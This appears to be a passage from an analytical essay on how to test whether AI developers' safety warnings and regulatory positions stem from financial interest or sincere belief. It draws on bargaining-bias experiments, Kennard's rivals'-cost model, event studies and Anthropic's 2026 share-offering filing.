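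An analyst who proposes this pathway is claiming something about what particular people thought before they decided. The pathway's weakness is that the analyst can easily credit executives with a calculation that only the analyst has made. A benefit that looks obvious in hindsight may not have occurred to anyone at the time, or the executives may have made the calculation and got a different answer.

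People acting on their own interests can also produce a collective position that none of them chose. The sociologist Andrew Pickering studied physicists choosing between two models, "charm" and "color". According to Ylikoski's summary, most worked on charm because it gave them solvable problems that suited their skills, and Pickering doesn't claim that they accepted it as true for this reason. But people tend to assume that scientists work on the theory they find most plausible, so the physicists' career choices made charm look like the general opinion of the field. Similarly, if many young researchers go into AI alignment because laboratories are hiring for it, outsiders may take the size of the field as a measure of how dangerous its members think AI is.

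### Self-serving belief

People sometimes come to believe what suits them without realizing it. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein tested this with colleagues in a series of bargaining experiments in the 1990s. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the design of the best-known experiment, from 1995.

Pairs of students read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had half an hour to agree on a payment. Every five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and if they failed to agree, they had to accept the award of a judge who had read the same material. Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award and could earn a dollar by coming within $5,000 of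 the actual figure, $30,560.

The experimenters varied when students learned which side they were on. Some knew before they read the testimony, and others learned only after reading it and making their guesses. When students learned their roles late, 94% of pairs settled, compared with 72% when they learned them early. In earlier experiments, pairs whose guesses were further apart had been less likely to settle, but that might only have been because stubborn people guess high and also bargain badly. Because the experimenters changed only the order of events, they could show that knowing one's side while reading made agreement harder.

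In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) used the same case with 98 business students, all of whom knew their roles from the start. Some pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The plaintiffs' average guess at the judge's award was $4,676 higher than the defendants' in those pairs and $21,783 higher in the others. Of the pairs that made the list, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. In the team's earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. Those who were told expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

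These subjects were students in a classroom, though there is some evidence from professionals. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that also found biased judgments of fairness. Autor cautions that the study was not an experiment and that the negotiators may have answered strategically. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, concludes from a review of the research that the bias generally survives both experience and attempts to correct it.

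The effect on settlement may be smaller than the 1995 result suggests. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated that experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who learned their roles early again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favored the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication as a success.

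There is better evidence that taking a side biases people's judgment. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied 391 law students who had argued or judged a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. Advocates were randomly assigned a side, and most of the students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. Reminding some of the students to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

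These students gained nothing by misjudging the case, and Spamann notes that such bias persists after people give up the role and no longer have any motive to distort their view. So the cause may have little to do with wanting to win. People more easily recall arguments they have made themselves. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives the example of an auditor who persuades a client to keep her firm by explaining how she can help it succeed. When she later reports on whether the client is likely to stay in business, those same reasons influence her. A lobbyist who spends a year arguing for Anthropic's favorite bill might come to overrate it in the same way, whether or not she owns shares. An analyst who finds a biased belief therefore can't assume that money caused it.

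It is also hard to show that a particular person's belief is biased because, as Spamann explains, no single prediction reveals a bias when nobody knows the truth. The law students' predictions revealed one because the students were randomly assigned to sides, so a systematic gap between the two groups meant that at least one group was wrong. People aren't randomly assigned to AI companies, and worried people may choose to work at Anthropic. Practicing lawyers also choose which side to work for, so Spamann doesn't put much weight on studies of their predictions in their own cases.

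An analyst who proposes this pathway also has to show that the person's interest favors the belief they hold. The most convenient belief for somebody who builds AI is presumably that it is safe to build, so Hubinger's alarming estimate of the risk is not an obvious case of wishful thinking. To attribute it to self-serving belief, a critic would have to name an interest that a high estimate serves better than a low one.

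### Selection by those who hire, fund or promote

A company can acquire convenient opinions without anyone changing their mind. Its managers only have to hire, fund or promote people who already hold those opinions, or who will do the convenient work for their own reasons.

MacKenzie's history of British statistics has a good example. Galton, and after him Pearson, led the only group in Britain working on statistical theory, and in MacKenzie's account they controlled its work closely and used their position to advance eugenics. Some of the statisticians under them may have cared only about mathematical puzzles or promotion, and MacKenzie says there is no way of telling. The explanation doesn't require them to have believed in eugenics. A junior statistician who wanted a career had good reason to work on the problems Pearson wanted solved, and he served eugenics by solving them.

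The social theorist Jon Elster described a similar case, which Ylikoski discusses. Academics ask the US Department of Defense to fund research they would have done anyway. The department funds some and turns down others, and the resulting research suits the military. Each academic can truthfully say that nobody told them what to do. Employees of an AI laboratory could say the same about their opinions on regulation, but that would tell us very little about why the laboratory is full of people who hold them.

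Ylikoski points out that the department picks proposals by the results it expects from them, so its intentions explain the outcome, whatever the scientists intend. To test this pathway at an AI company, an analyst would do better to study the managers who make hiring decisions, and the applicants they rejected, than to interview staff about their sincerity.

Selection explains why most of a company's staff hold a view, but it doesn't explain why any one of them does. If Anthropic hired Hubinger because he was worried about AI, the hiring doesn't explain why he was worried. Selection also explains little about the details of a position. Ylikoski thinks the interests of Galton and Pearson account for few of the details of their group's statistics, and a company's hiring is similarly unlikely to explain why its policy team asked for one reporting deadline rather than another.

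### Survival, and explanation by useful effects

A position can become common because it is profitable, even if nobody adopted it for that reason. For example, the founders of a dozen AI startups might take different public attitudes to risk for reasons unrelated to money. If investors prefer the founders who sound cautious, and the other startups run out of cash, all the surviving companies will sound cautious.

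Explaining a warning by the investment it attracts is a functional explanation, one that explains a thing by its useful effects. Such explanations seem backward, since a cause has to come before its effect and the investment comes after the warning. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended them in 1978, arguing that they can rest on "consequence laws", regularities in which a thing comes about whenever it would have a certain effect. Suppose companies became cautious in every industry where caution would attract investors, and in no others. On Cohen's view, this would be evidence that the benefit explains the caution, even if nobody yet knew how.

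Elster demanded more. As Ylikoski reports, he held that a function explains a pattern of behavior only if five conditions hold:

1. The behavior has the effect in question.
2. The effect benefits some group.
3. The people who produce the behavior don't intend the effect.
4. The group that benefits doesn't recognize the effect, or at least doesn't recognize that the behavior causes it.
5. The effect keeps the behavior going, through a feedback process that passes through the group.

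Elster's main complaint was that sociologists showed that a practice was useful and took the feedback for granted. Commentators on AI often do the same. The claim that warnings attract investment meets the first two conditions if it is true, but it doesn't explain the warnings until somebody shows how the investment leads to more of them, for instance because the companies that issue warnings grow and the others shrink.

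Ylikoski keeps the first condition and the demand for feedback, and rejects the rest. He argues against the requirement that a group must benefit by citing Cohen's example of a practice that sustains itself although nobody gains from it. An air force flies suicide missions, which inspire reckless young people to enlist and fly more of them.

He argues against the requirements about intention and recognition using political scientist Morris Fiorina's explanation of the growth of the American bureaucracy. Members of Congress give government agencies more power, so voters have more dealings with the agencies and ask their representatives for help. The representatives who help them win re-election, but this work distracts them from lawmaking, so they give the agencies still more power. The process works whether or not the representatives understand it. If they notice it and start exploiting it,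 the agencies may grow faster, but the same feedback still explains the growth. By the same reasoning, the survival pathway still holds when a founder realizes that caution attracts investors.

Ylikoski also accuses Elster of a double standard. Elster requires social scientists to specify the feedback in every case, but he lets biologists appeal to natural selection in general and doesn't ask for a mechanism in ordinary causal explanations. Ylikoski replies that all explanations need a mechanism. If he is right, an analyst who says that Anthropic's warnings came from the evidence about AI should also be able to describe how that evidence reached the decision-makers and how they interpreted it.

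For AI developers, Elster's demand is the more practical standard. Establishing Cohen's regularities would require many cases, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. Most of them are young, so unprofitable positions haven't had much time to disappear. With so few companies, one could also prosper because of a good product, and its opinions about safety could spread with its success whether or not they were profitable. Ylikoski compares this to genetic drift, in which a trait spreads by chance.

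Survival also can't explain where a position came from. At most it explains why the position lasted or spread, and only compared with alternatives that somebody tried. If no frontier developer ever stayed silent about risk, we can't say that silence lost out.

### The rivals to test alongside

Once the analyst has written out the interest-based explanation, she should write out its rivals so that each explains why the actor took the same position rather than the same alternative. Otherwise she may compare an explanation of why OpenAI talks about risk with an explanation of why it preferred one bill to another.

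The belief-based account is the obvious rival to interest-based accounts, but evidence that somebody sincerely fears AI doesn't rule out all of the latter. It counts strongly against the idea that the person is lying, but hardly at all against self-serving belief, because people really hold self-serving beliefs. Babcock and Loewenstein's students were rewarded for guessing accurately and still leaned toward their own side, so they presumably meant what they guessed. Sincerity doesn't count against selection either, since a laboratory that hires only worried people will have a sincerely worried staff. Albergotti's judgment that Amodei and Clark weren't faking is therefore a reason to reject deliberate deception, but it is hardly evidence against self-serving belief or selection.

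To compete with explanations by interest, a belief-based explanation has to include the claim that, without the interest, the person would still have held the belief or the company would still have employed people who held it. The same applies to people who oppose safety rules. Huang may be entirely sincere in defending open models, and selling chips for a living may still have helped convince him.

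Values or ideology can produce a position without any particular belief about AI risk. An investor who dislikes regulation in general will probably dislike AI regulation, even if he thinks AI is dangerous and would benefit from the regulation himself. O'Mahoney mentions that scholars of international relations distinguish a logic of consequences, in which people ask what an action will bring about, from a logic of appropriateness, in which they ask what someone in their position ought to do. A scientist who speaks up because she thinks scientists owe the public a warning is following the logic of appropriateness.

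Legal duty is an explanation that is easy to overlook. American companies that sell shares to the public must disclose serious risks to their business, so a frightening paragraph in OpenAI's or Anthropic's share-offering documents may be there because lawyers insisted on it. A safety document that a developer publishes in California may exist because SB 53 requires it. In such cases, it is useful to compare what the company wrote with the minimum the law required.

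Companies and governments also respond to pressure from staff or the public. For example, an executive whose staff had signed the petition for tools to slow AI could endorse the idea mainly to avoid conflict with them. This motive overlaps with interest, because a company that ignores its engineers may lose them. The analyst should decide in advance whether keeping staff counts as one of the interests she is testing. If she decides only after the profit explanation has failed, she can make it appear to hold by calling the staff's goodwill a kind of profit.

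Imitation can also explain a position. A small developer might publish a safety policy because the large ones have, without anyone there thinking much about risk or revenue. A government might copy another country's law because a finished text is easier to pass than a new one. In such cases, the original author's interests or beliefs may explain the content, while the copier's interests explain very little.

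Several of these explanations may be true at once. O'Mahoney gives the example of a government that invades a neighbor to show its resolve, satisfy voters and seize resources, and that might not have invaded if any of these reasons had been missing. He suggests treating such a set of reasons as a single explanation. An analyst may think that OpenAI would not have endorsed the Massachusetts bill unless it both felt fear and had little to lose by endorsing it. She can test that claim if she states both reasons at the outset, rather than adding fear after the other reason alone has failed to explain the endorsement.

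## Measuring a developer's interest without looking at its position

An analyst who wants to test whether OpenAI preferred a Massachusetts bill without six-monthly tests because the tests would have cut its profit has to know what they would have cost. If she infers the cost from OpenAI's preference, her argument is circular. She needs an independent measure, which is an estimate of an actor's interest made without using the position it is meant to explain. For an AI developer, she can base one on the costs of complying with a rule, what the company sells, share prices, or what the company has to tell its investors.

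### What a rule costs a company and its rivals

In 2004 Colorado's voters approved a renewable energy standard for the state's electricity, which Xcel Energy, the largest provider, had opposed. Xcel soon found that the standard was much harder on its main competitors, which ran older natural gas plants, and that it was gaining customers while easily meeting its own obligations. In 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter standard. Xcel had misjudged its own interest in 2004, so an analyst who inferred that interest from its position at the time would also have been wrong.

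*The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard 2020) uses this case to introduce a model of when companies gain from rules that cost them money. The model builds on 1980s work by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman on raising rivals' costs.

Two firms, i and j, sell the same product. The price is α − qi − qj, where α reflects the size of demand and qi and qj are the amounts the firms produce. A rule of strictness r adds r/F to the cost of each unit a firm makes, where F measures how well the firm is adapted to the rule. For example, the aluminum producer Alcoa had a high F for climate rules because it had secured hydroelectric power for most of its smelting. Its competitor Noranda had a low F because its only smelter bought power from a utility that burned coal.

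Each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. For firm i this is (α − qj − r/Fi)/2. Solving that equation together with the matching one for firm j gives qi = (α + r(1/Fj − 2/Fi))/3. Firm i's profit on each unit turns out to equal the number of units it makes, so its total profit is the square of its output:

profit of firm i = (α + r(1/Fj − 2/Fi))² / 9

When either firm's unit cost rises, the price rises by a third of the increase. Firm i gains that third if its rival's cost rose, but loses the other two thirds if its own cost rose, so its own cost counts double in the formula. A stricter rule therefore raises firm i's profit only if Fi is more than twice Fj.

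Let α be 12 and r be 2. Without the rule, each firm earns 16. If one firm has an F of 4 and the other an F of 1, the rule raises the first firm's profit to 18.8 and cuts the second's to 8.0. But if the F values are 1.5 and 1, both profits fall, to 14.3 and 9.7. The better-adapted firm loses much less than its rival, and its share of sales rises from 50% to about 55%, but it would still be better off without the rule. So evidence that a rule would hurt a company's rivals more than the company, or even that the company would gain market share, isn't enough to show that the rule would raise the company's profit.

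The advantage a firm needs to gain from a rule shrinks as the number of firms in the market grows. According to the supplement to *The Enemy of My Enemy*, when a rule covers all N firms in a market, a firm gains if its F exceeds N/(N − 1) times the harmonic mean of the others' F, an average that gives extra weight to the worst-adapted firms. The factor is 1.5 with three firms and 1.25 with five. In markets of either size, more than one firm can gain from the same rule.

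Kennard tested the idea on a bill to cap and trade carbon emissions, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2009. The data covered 8,216 publicly traded American firms in 276 industries. Kennard counted a firm as a supporter if it both disclosed lobbying on the bill and backed it in public. Kennard estimated the costs to a firm's competitors from the share of them in zip codes where power plants burned a lot of coal or, in a separate analysis, in zip codes with coal in the ground. Gaps in the data reduced the two analyses to about 530 and 2,720 firms.

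Firms whose competitors faced high costs were more likely to support the bill. An increase in either measure of one standard deviation above its average, a typical amount of variation between firms, raised the probability of support by around 70% relative to the base rate. Few firms lobbied for the bill, so the absolute increase was small. Costs at a firm's own location made no statistically significant difference, which surprised Kennard and suggests that relative costs mattered more than absolute ones.

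Kennard describes these results as correlations, and they can't show why any particular firm, such as Alcoa, supported the bill. But the measure of interest is a good one, because the coal was in the ground long before Congress considered the bill and its presence doesn't depend on any company's opinion about the climate.

Something like that is harder to find for AI. An analyst could estimate a developer's F from how much of what a rule requires it already does, but this measure of interest may include an earlier safety position. A company that already tests its models and publishes the results can comply with a testing law at little expense, but it may have started testing because it was worried about its models. The analyst would do better to use things a developer has for other reasons, such as its revenue or its workforce, which for Anthropic was about 5,300 people at the end of September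 2026.

### Who would pay under SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than $100 million worth of computing to train. SB 53, which took effect in 2026, instead applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold Amodei cited. Smaller developers of very large models have some lighter duties. A new, well-funded company with no customers could have fallen under SB 1047 by training a single large model, but it would escape most of SB 53. Either bill would have little effect on a startup that builds an app on another company's model.

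Kennard's model also covers firms that are exempt from a rule. In the version with international trade, foreign firms sell in the home market but are exempt from its rules, and their profits always rise as the rules get stricter. A startup below a rule's size threshold is in the same position. The table shows the formulas' results for such cases, again with α at 12 and r at 2, and with no added cost for the exempt firm.

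| Firms in the market | Profits without the rule | Profits with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| F = 4 and F = 1 | 16 and 16 | 18.8 and 8.0 |
| F = 1.5 and F = 1 | 16 and 16 | 14.3 and 9.7 |
| F = 4 and an exempt firm | 16 and 16 | 13.4 and 17.4 |
| F = 4, F = 1 and an exempt firm | 9, 9 and 9 | 9.8, 2.6 and 13.1 |

If a large developer's only competitor is exempt from the rule, the developer loses, however well adapted it is. If the market also has a second large developer, the first can still gain, but its F must now be more than three times the second's, and the exempt firm gains more than it does. On this model, Anthropic could have profited from SB 53 only at the expense of another large developer, not at the expense of startups as Sacks charged. Anyone who claims it did so has to show a big difference in costs between companies that all employ many lawyers and engineers.

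The model also assumes that a rule makes each unit more expensive to produce. But much of what SB 53 requires costs a developer about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, because it only has to write and publish a safety framework once. A fixed cost like this reduces profit without changing how much anyone produces or what they charge, so a rival's fixed cost helps a developer only if it makes the rival close or keeps it from entering the market.

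Kennard's basic model leaves out that possibility by assuming that barriers keep new firms out of the market. In an appendix, Kennard allows for entry and notes that regulation can deter newcomers, which gives established firms another reason to support it. Thresholds weaken this effect in AI but may not remove it. A startup's investors will ask what the law will require of it once its revenue passes $500 million. A later legislature could lower the threshold, or Congress could copy the law without the exemption. An analyst may count such possibilities as part of a developer's interest, but she should say beforehand how likely she thinks they are. Otherwise she can defend any claim that a developer supports a law because it hurts startups by imagining a future law that would hurt them.

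Reputation is missing too, since a developer may win customers by supporting a safety law even if the law itself only costs it money. A developer may also want its competitors to be careful. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Anthropic told investors that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its own business. Anthropic could therefore profit from a rule that makes its rivals safer, even if it took no customers from them. This interest is especially hard to separate from belief, because it only exists if accidents are a real danger.

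### What the company sells

A developer's business model gives a rough idea of which rules would hurt it, and is easy to find out without looking at what the developer says about regulation. Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from AI, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported in October 2026, so unlike Google or Meta it has no advertising business to fall back on. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a rule that delayed every new model by a few months would be expensive for Anthropic, particularly if competitors didn't have to wait.

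The same article shows that a developer's measured interest can depend heavily on the choice of statistic. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. A critic who wants to show that Anthropic is desperate to restrict open models can cite the traffic, and a defender can cite the spending. Spending is closer to profit, but the change in traffic may be a better guide to what Anthropic fears will happen next. Either could be a sensible measure if the analyst chose it before knowing which answer would support her explanation.

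Figures like these can also rule out a suspected motive. Government agencies bring Anthropic less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, so a wish to keep its current federal contracts can't explain much of its positions. Two business customers account for about a fifth, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), so it would be worth knowing if both wanted a bill to fail.

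Inferring a company's interest from its type of business can be misleading. A law against open models might cost Nvidia some chip sales, but Nvidia has also bought shares in Anthropic, and those might gain value. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models. To work out what any of these companies would gain from a rule, the analyst has to estimate the gain or loss to each of its businesses and investments and add them up.

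### Share prices

Investors have money at stake in estimating how a law will affect a company, and share prices reflect their estimates. An event study compares how a company's shares moved after some news with how they would likely have moved without it.

The analyst first estimates how the shares usually move with the market. Suppose they usually rise 1.5% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 1% on the day of the news and the shares rise only 0.5%, the "abnormal return" is −1 percentage point. She then checks whether the shares often stray that far on ordinary days, because if they do, the news may not have caused the difference.

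Kennard ran an event study of the 2009 climate bill with data from 25 days before and 10 days after the House vote, leaving out the five days before the vote in case investors had begun to anticipate the result. Shares in manufacturing companies did worse than expected on average, as one would predict for a costly law. In many industries, however, a minority of firms did better than expected, so investors seem to have thought some companies would profit from the bill.

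A share price reacts only to news that investors didn't already expect. *Law on the Market?* (2015), a study of share prices and US Supreme Court decisions, gives the example of a company that has lost in a lower court and that everyone expects to lose again. Its share price already reflects the damage when the ruling comes. Similarly, if investors had given an AI bill an 80% chance of passing, its passage would move a developer's share price by only a fifth of the law's effect, so a law that cut the developer's value by 5% would seem to cut it by about 1%. A surprise veto is therefore much better for measuring a developer's interest than a signing that everyone expected, which is nearly useless.

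*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, is an event study of share prices around April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act. Firms that combined a deep presence in the EU with fast hiring of AI workers had higher returns, and the effect was stronger for firms with earlier experience of compliance. Firm size and lobbying did not explain the higher returns. These firms also increased the European share of their revenue when their peers were less established there. Kennard's model predicts this pattern, with experience of EU rules in place of cheap clean energy.

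Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, a harsher measure that began on March 31, 2023, had a different effect. Shares in Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban, according to a study by Jeremy Bertomeu, Yupeng Lin, Yibin Liu and Zhenghui Ni, summarized in Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. Most of the firms in studies like these use AI rather than build frontier models, so the results show that investors care about AI rules but don't measure what OpenAI or Anthropic would gain or lose from one.

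Nobody could have run an event study on either company when California was debating SB 1047 and SB 53, because neither was publicly traded. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose share price also depends on search and advertising. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to list its shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), so analysts can now start collecting the data.

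She would choose regulatory news that surprised people, estimate how Anthropic's shares had followed the market until about a week before the news, and calculate the abnormal return over the few days after it. She would do the same for listed competitors. If the rule raises rivals' costs to Anthropic's advantage, Anthropic's shares should rise while theirs fall. If all the shares fall, and Anthropic's fall least, Anthropic is like the firm with an F of 1.5. The rule has hurt it less than its rivals, but it still has no financial reason to want the rule.

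Using the share price raises several practical problems. By early December, Anthropic's shares had traded for only about two weeks, fewer days than Kennard used to estimate normal price movements. The shares are also volatile. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 on the first day. An effect of 1% or 2% would be invisible amid movements of that size. The price may also move on dates when insiders become free to sell, so she should avoid those dates.

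Share prices can also move because of other news that arrives at the same time. In the weeks before Anthropic's listing, AI shares swung sharply as investors worried about debt for data centers and a possible crackdown by Democrats after the midterms, and then Jensen Huang suddenly left Nvidia (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, 2026). Anyone who treated the whole movement as the market's estimate of the cost of regulation would be badly wrong.

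A longer window lets in more unrelated news, but a short one can miss gradual price changes. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that the firms whose shares are most sensitive to AI did especially well around the release of major models, though an important part of their advantage built up gradually at other times. If investors react as slowly to news about AI laws, a window of a few days will catch only some of the effect.

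### What Anthropic told investors

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public has to file a registration statement, known as an S-1, and investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it. Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026. The State of AI, a website, argued that talking about existential risk had little downside for Anthropic until then, and had even helped it stand out from competitors, but that doing so in the filing exposed it to liability.

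The passages about Anthropic's own lobbying are the most relevant to raising rivals' costs. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes the company's warning that the rules it advocates could add to its compliance burden, limit its products or "slow our growth relative to competitors". Anthropic also wrote that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny of it than of less transparent companies. Taken at face value, these statements mean that Anthropic's policies might burden it more than its rivals, contrary to what its accusers suppose.

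I'd be wary of taking these risk disclosures at face value, though. Investors may sue a company for leaving out a risk that later comes true, but they are unlikely to sue it for listing one that never does, so its lawyers have good reason to include anything that could conceivably happen. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, says that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. A company that privately expected a law it supported to cripple its competitors would probably still have warned that the law could slow its own growth. It would not have told the public that it backed the law to hurt competitors.

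We can't conclude much from the length of the risk section either. Anthropic used 93 of its 335 pages for risks, while SpaceX, which listed in June, used 38 of more than 250. Some of the difference may reflect real concern, and some may reflect an unusual product and careful lawyers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's prospectus played down the danger quite a lot, along with the company's willingness to pay for safety. Readers can disagree about whether the prospectus is alarming or bland, but neither reading gives an independent measure of the company's interest, because what a company writes about AI risk is itself a safety position.

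The numbers in the filing are more useful. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports several from an amended version dated November 2. Anthropic had revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of the year and held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Anthropic owes much of this however badly its business does, so a pause that cut its sales would leave most of the bills in place. The company therefore has a large financial interest in not pausing, whatever its executives say about the need to slow down.

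The filing also describes setbacks Anthropic has already had in its dealings with the government. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and in June export restrictions led it to disable two models for all customers. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company foresees more trouble because of its positions, such as investigations or worse treatment in government contracts, but expects to keep taking such positions. Such setbacks are relevant to explaining a position by interest only if the company expected them when it took the position.

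The date matters for the other figures too. Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion, about 25% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. An analyst explaining what the company said about SB 53 in 2025 should measure its interests at that time, when it was much smaller. The 2026 filing is mainly useful for explaining its positions from 2026 onward.

### Whose interest, and over how long

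So far "Anthropic" has stood for several groups whose interests may differ. The seven founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, so public shareholders can't outvote them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The founders own about 10% of the company, which was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. They sold more than 23 million shares at the listing for about $1.9 billion, so most of their wealth still depends on the company's future.

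Other people have shorter horizons. Employees who aren't founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day. Most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the founders may have to wait a year. Some employees have pledged shares to charity, so a higher price would benefit their chosen causes rather than themselves. Amazon and Google profit when Anthropic's shares rise and when Anthropic spends money on their data centers.

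Suppose Congress considers a bill that would delay Anthropic's next model by six months. If Anthropic opposes the bill, a commentator can say that the staff wanted a high share price until they could sell. If it supports the bill, she can say that the founders expect to run the company for decades and don't want an accident to ruin it. If it stays neutral, she can suggest that the cloud companies pressured it. She could document each of these interests from the S-1, but if she chooses among them after she knows Anthropic's position, her argument is circular again.

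The more interests an analyst can choose from, the easier it is to find one that fits a company's position. If four groups each had an interest for or against a bill, and the direction were a coin toss for each, all four would agree only one time in eight. The other seven times, there would be a group on each side, so she could find an interest that fitted whatever the company did. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post about Anthropic's ethics, makes an accusation of this type when it links the company's opposition to a rule on checking customers' identities to Amazon's interests. The accusation may be right, but Amazon's interest explains Anthropic's position only if Amazon had some influence over it. We would also want to know about the occasions when Anthropic went against Amazon's interests.

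Whether a rule is in even a single owner's interest can depend on the period we measure. Suppose a rule costs a developer $2 billion a year for two years, then earns it $1 billion a year because a competitor has given up. Without discounting, the developer is $3 billion worse off over three years but $4 billion better off over ten. A commentator who is free to choose the period can therefore use the developer's interest to explain either support for the rule or opposition to it.

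The remedy is to write down the measure of interest before looking at the developer's position. For Anthropic and the bill on delays, the analyst might estimate how much the bill would change the company's profit over three years, compared with having no bill, using figures from the last filing before the bill appeared. Since the founders control the votes, she might add the effect on the value of their shares over the same period. She should name the competitors she will count and say how she will treat the chance of stricter rules later. Ideally she would publish the estimate before Anthropic announces its position, or give the job to a colleague who doesn't know it. She should then use the same method for OpenAI, Nvidia and companies that fight the bill.

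Sometimes the bill could cost Anthropic $1 billion or earn it $1 billion, depending on assumptions that nobody can check. The analyst should then report that profit doesn't predict either position. She might suspect that the staff's wish to sell their shares was the real motive. That hypothesis is reasonable, but she thought of it after seeing what Anthropic did, so she has to test it on another decision.

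## Deriving predictions and deciding how much each finding counts

Larkfield, an invented AI developer, supports a bill that would require outside audits of large models. Without looking at Larkfield's position on the bill, an analyst has estimated that the audits would raise its profit by driving a smaller rival out of business. She has avoided circular reasoning, but she still doesn't know whether the expected profit influenced Larkfield's decision. Its leaders may support the bill because they fear large models.

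Next, she works out what else should be true if profit explains the support, and what else if fear does. An observable implication is something we should find if an explanation is true and would be less likely to find if it is false. Van Evera (1997), in *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories*, warns against predictions that only restate the explanation, such as "we should see Larkfield pursuing profit". A better prediction is that Larkfield will stop lobbying for the bill if the legislature exempts the rival, because this could turn out to be wrong if Larkfield keeps lobbying.

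### Predictions that the accounts do and don't share

The table gives predictions for a developer that warns of danger or supports a safety rule. In the cells marked "Same", both accounts lead us to expect the same finding, so it doesn't help us choose between them. For a company that opposes a rule, the belief in question is that the rule would do harm.

| What to look at | If interest explains the position | If belief explains the position |
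|---|---|---|
| Timing | The position appears or hardens soon after the developer acquires the interest | It appears or hardens soon after the developer sees new evidence of danger |
| Timing, when a much stronger model arrives just before a share offering | *Same:* more warnings | *Same:* more warnings |
| Differences between actors | Developers with similar businesses agree, even if their researchers have seen different things | People who have seen similar things agree, even if their stakes differ |
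| Differences between actors, when the company with the most to gain also employs the most worried people | *Same:* that company warns the loudest | *Same:* that company warns the loudest |
| Change in the interest | Support fades once the rule no longer benefits the developer | Support continues |
| Change in the interest, when the danger goes away too | *Same:* support fades | *Same:* support fades |
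| Detailed terms | The developer asks for terms that burden its rivals, even if they do little for safety | It asks for terms that do a lot for safety, even if they burden the developer itself |
| Detailed terms, when one term does both | *Same:* the developer asks for it | *Same:* the developer asks for it |
| Differences between audiences | The danger grows or shrinks with what each audience can offer | The estimate of the danger stays about the same |
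| Differences between audiences, in wording only | *Same:* simpler language for the public than for engineers | *Same:* simpler language for the public than for engineers |
| Conflict between position and interest | The developer does what pays and drops or bends the position | It keeps to the position and bears the cost |
| Conflict, when keeping to the position costs little or wins customers | *Same:* the developer keeps to it | *Same:* the developer keeps to it |

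Timing is especially easy to misread. Van Evera points out that sales of mittens and snow blowers rise together in the northern United States because winter causes both. Similarly, a much stronger AI model can attract investors and frighten researchers in the same month, so a company's warnings may come just before its share offering whether the motive is sincere concern or financial interest.

A critic can easily put a lot of effort into a finding that both accounts predict. O'Mahoney mentions Elster's suggestion to test whether the Bush administration really invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction by checking whether it took steps to protect its troops from them. A critic could similarly check whether a developer that calls its model dangerous protects it from theft. But a developer that cared only about money would also protect its most valuable property. The critic would learn more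 from a precaution with no commercial use, such as limits on how the company's own researchers may use an unreleased model, if those limits slow their work. Even then, a missing precaution may only show that the company is badly organized, just as O'Mahoney notes that poor planning could explain a failure to protect the troops in Iraq.

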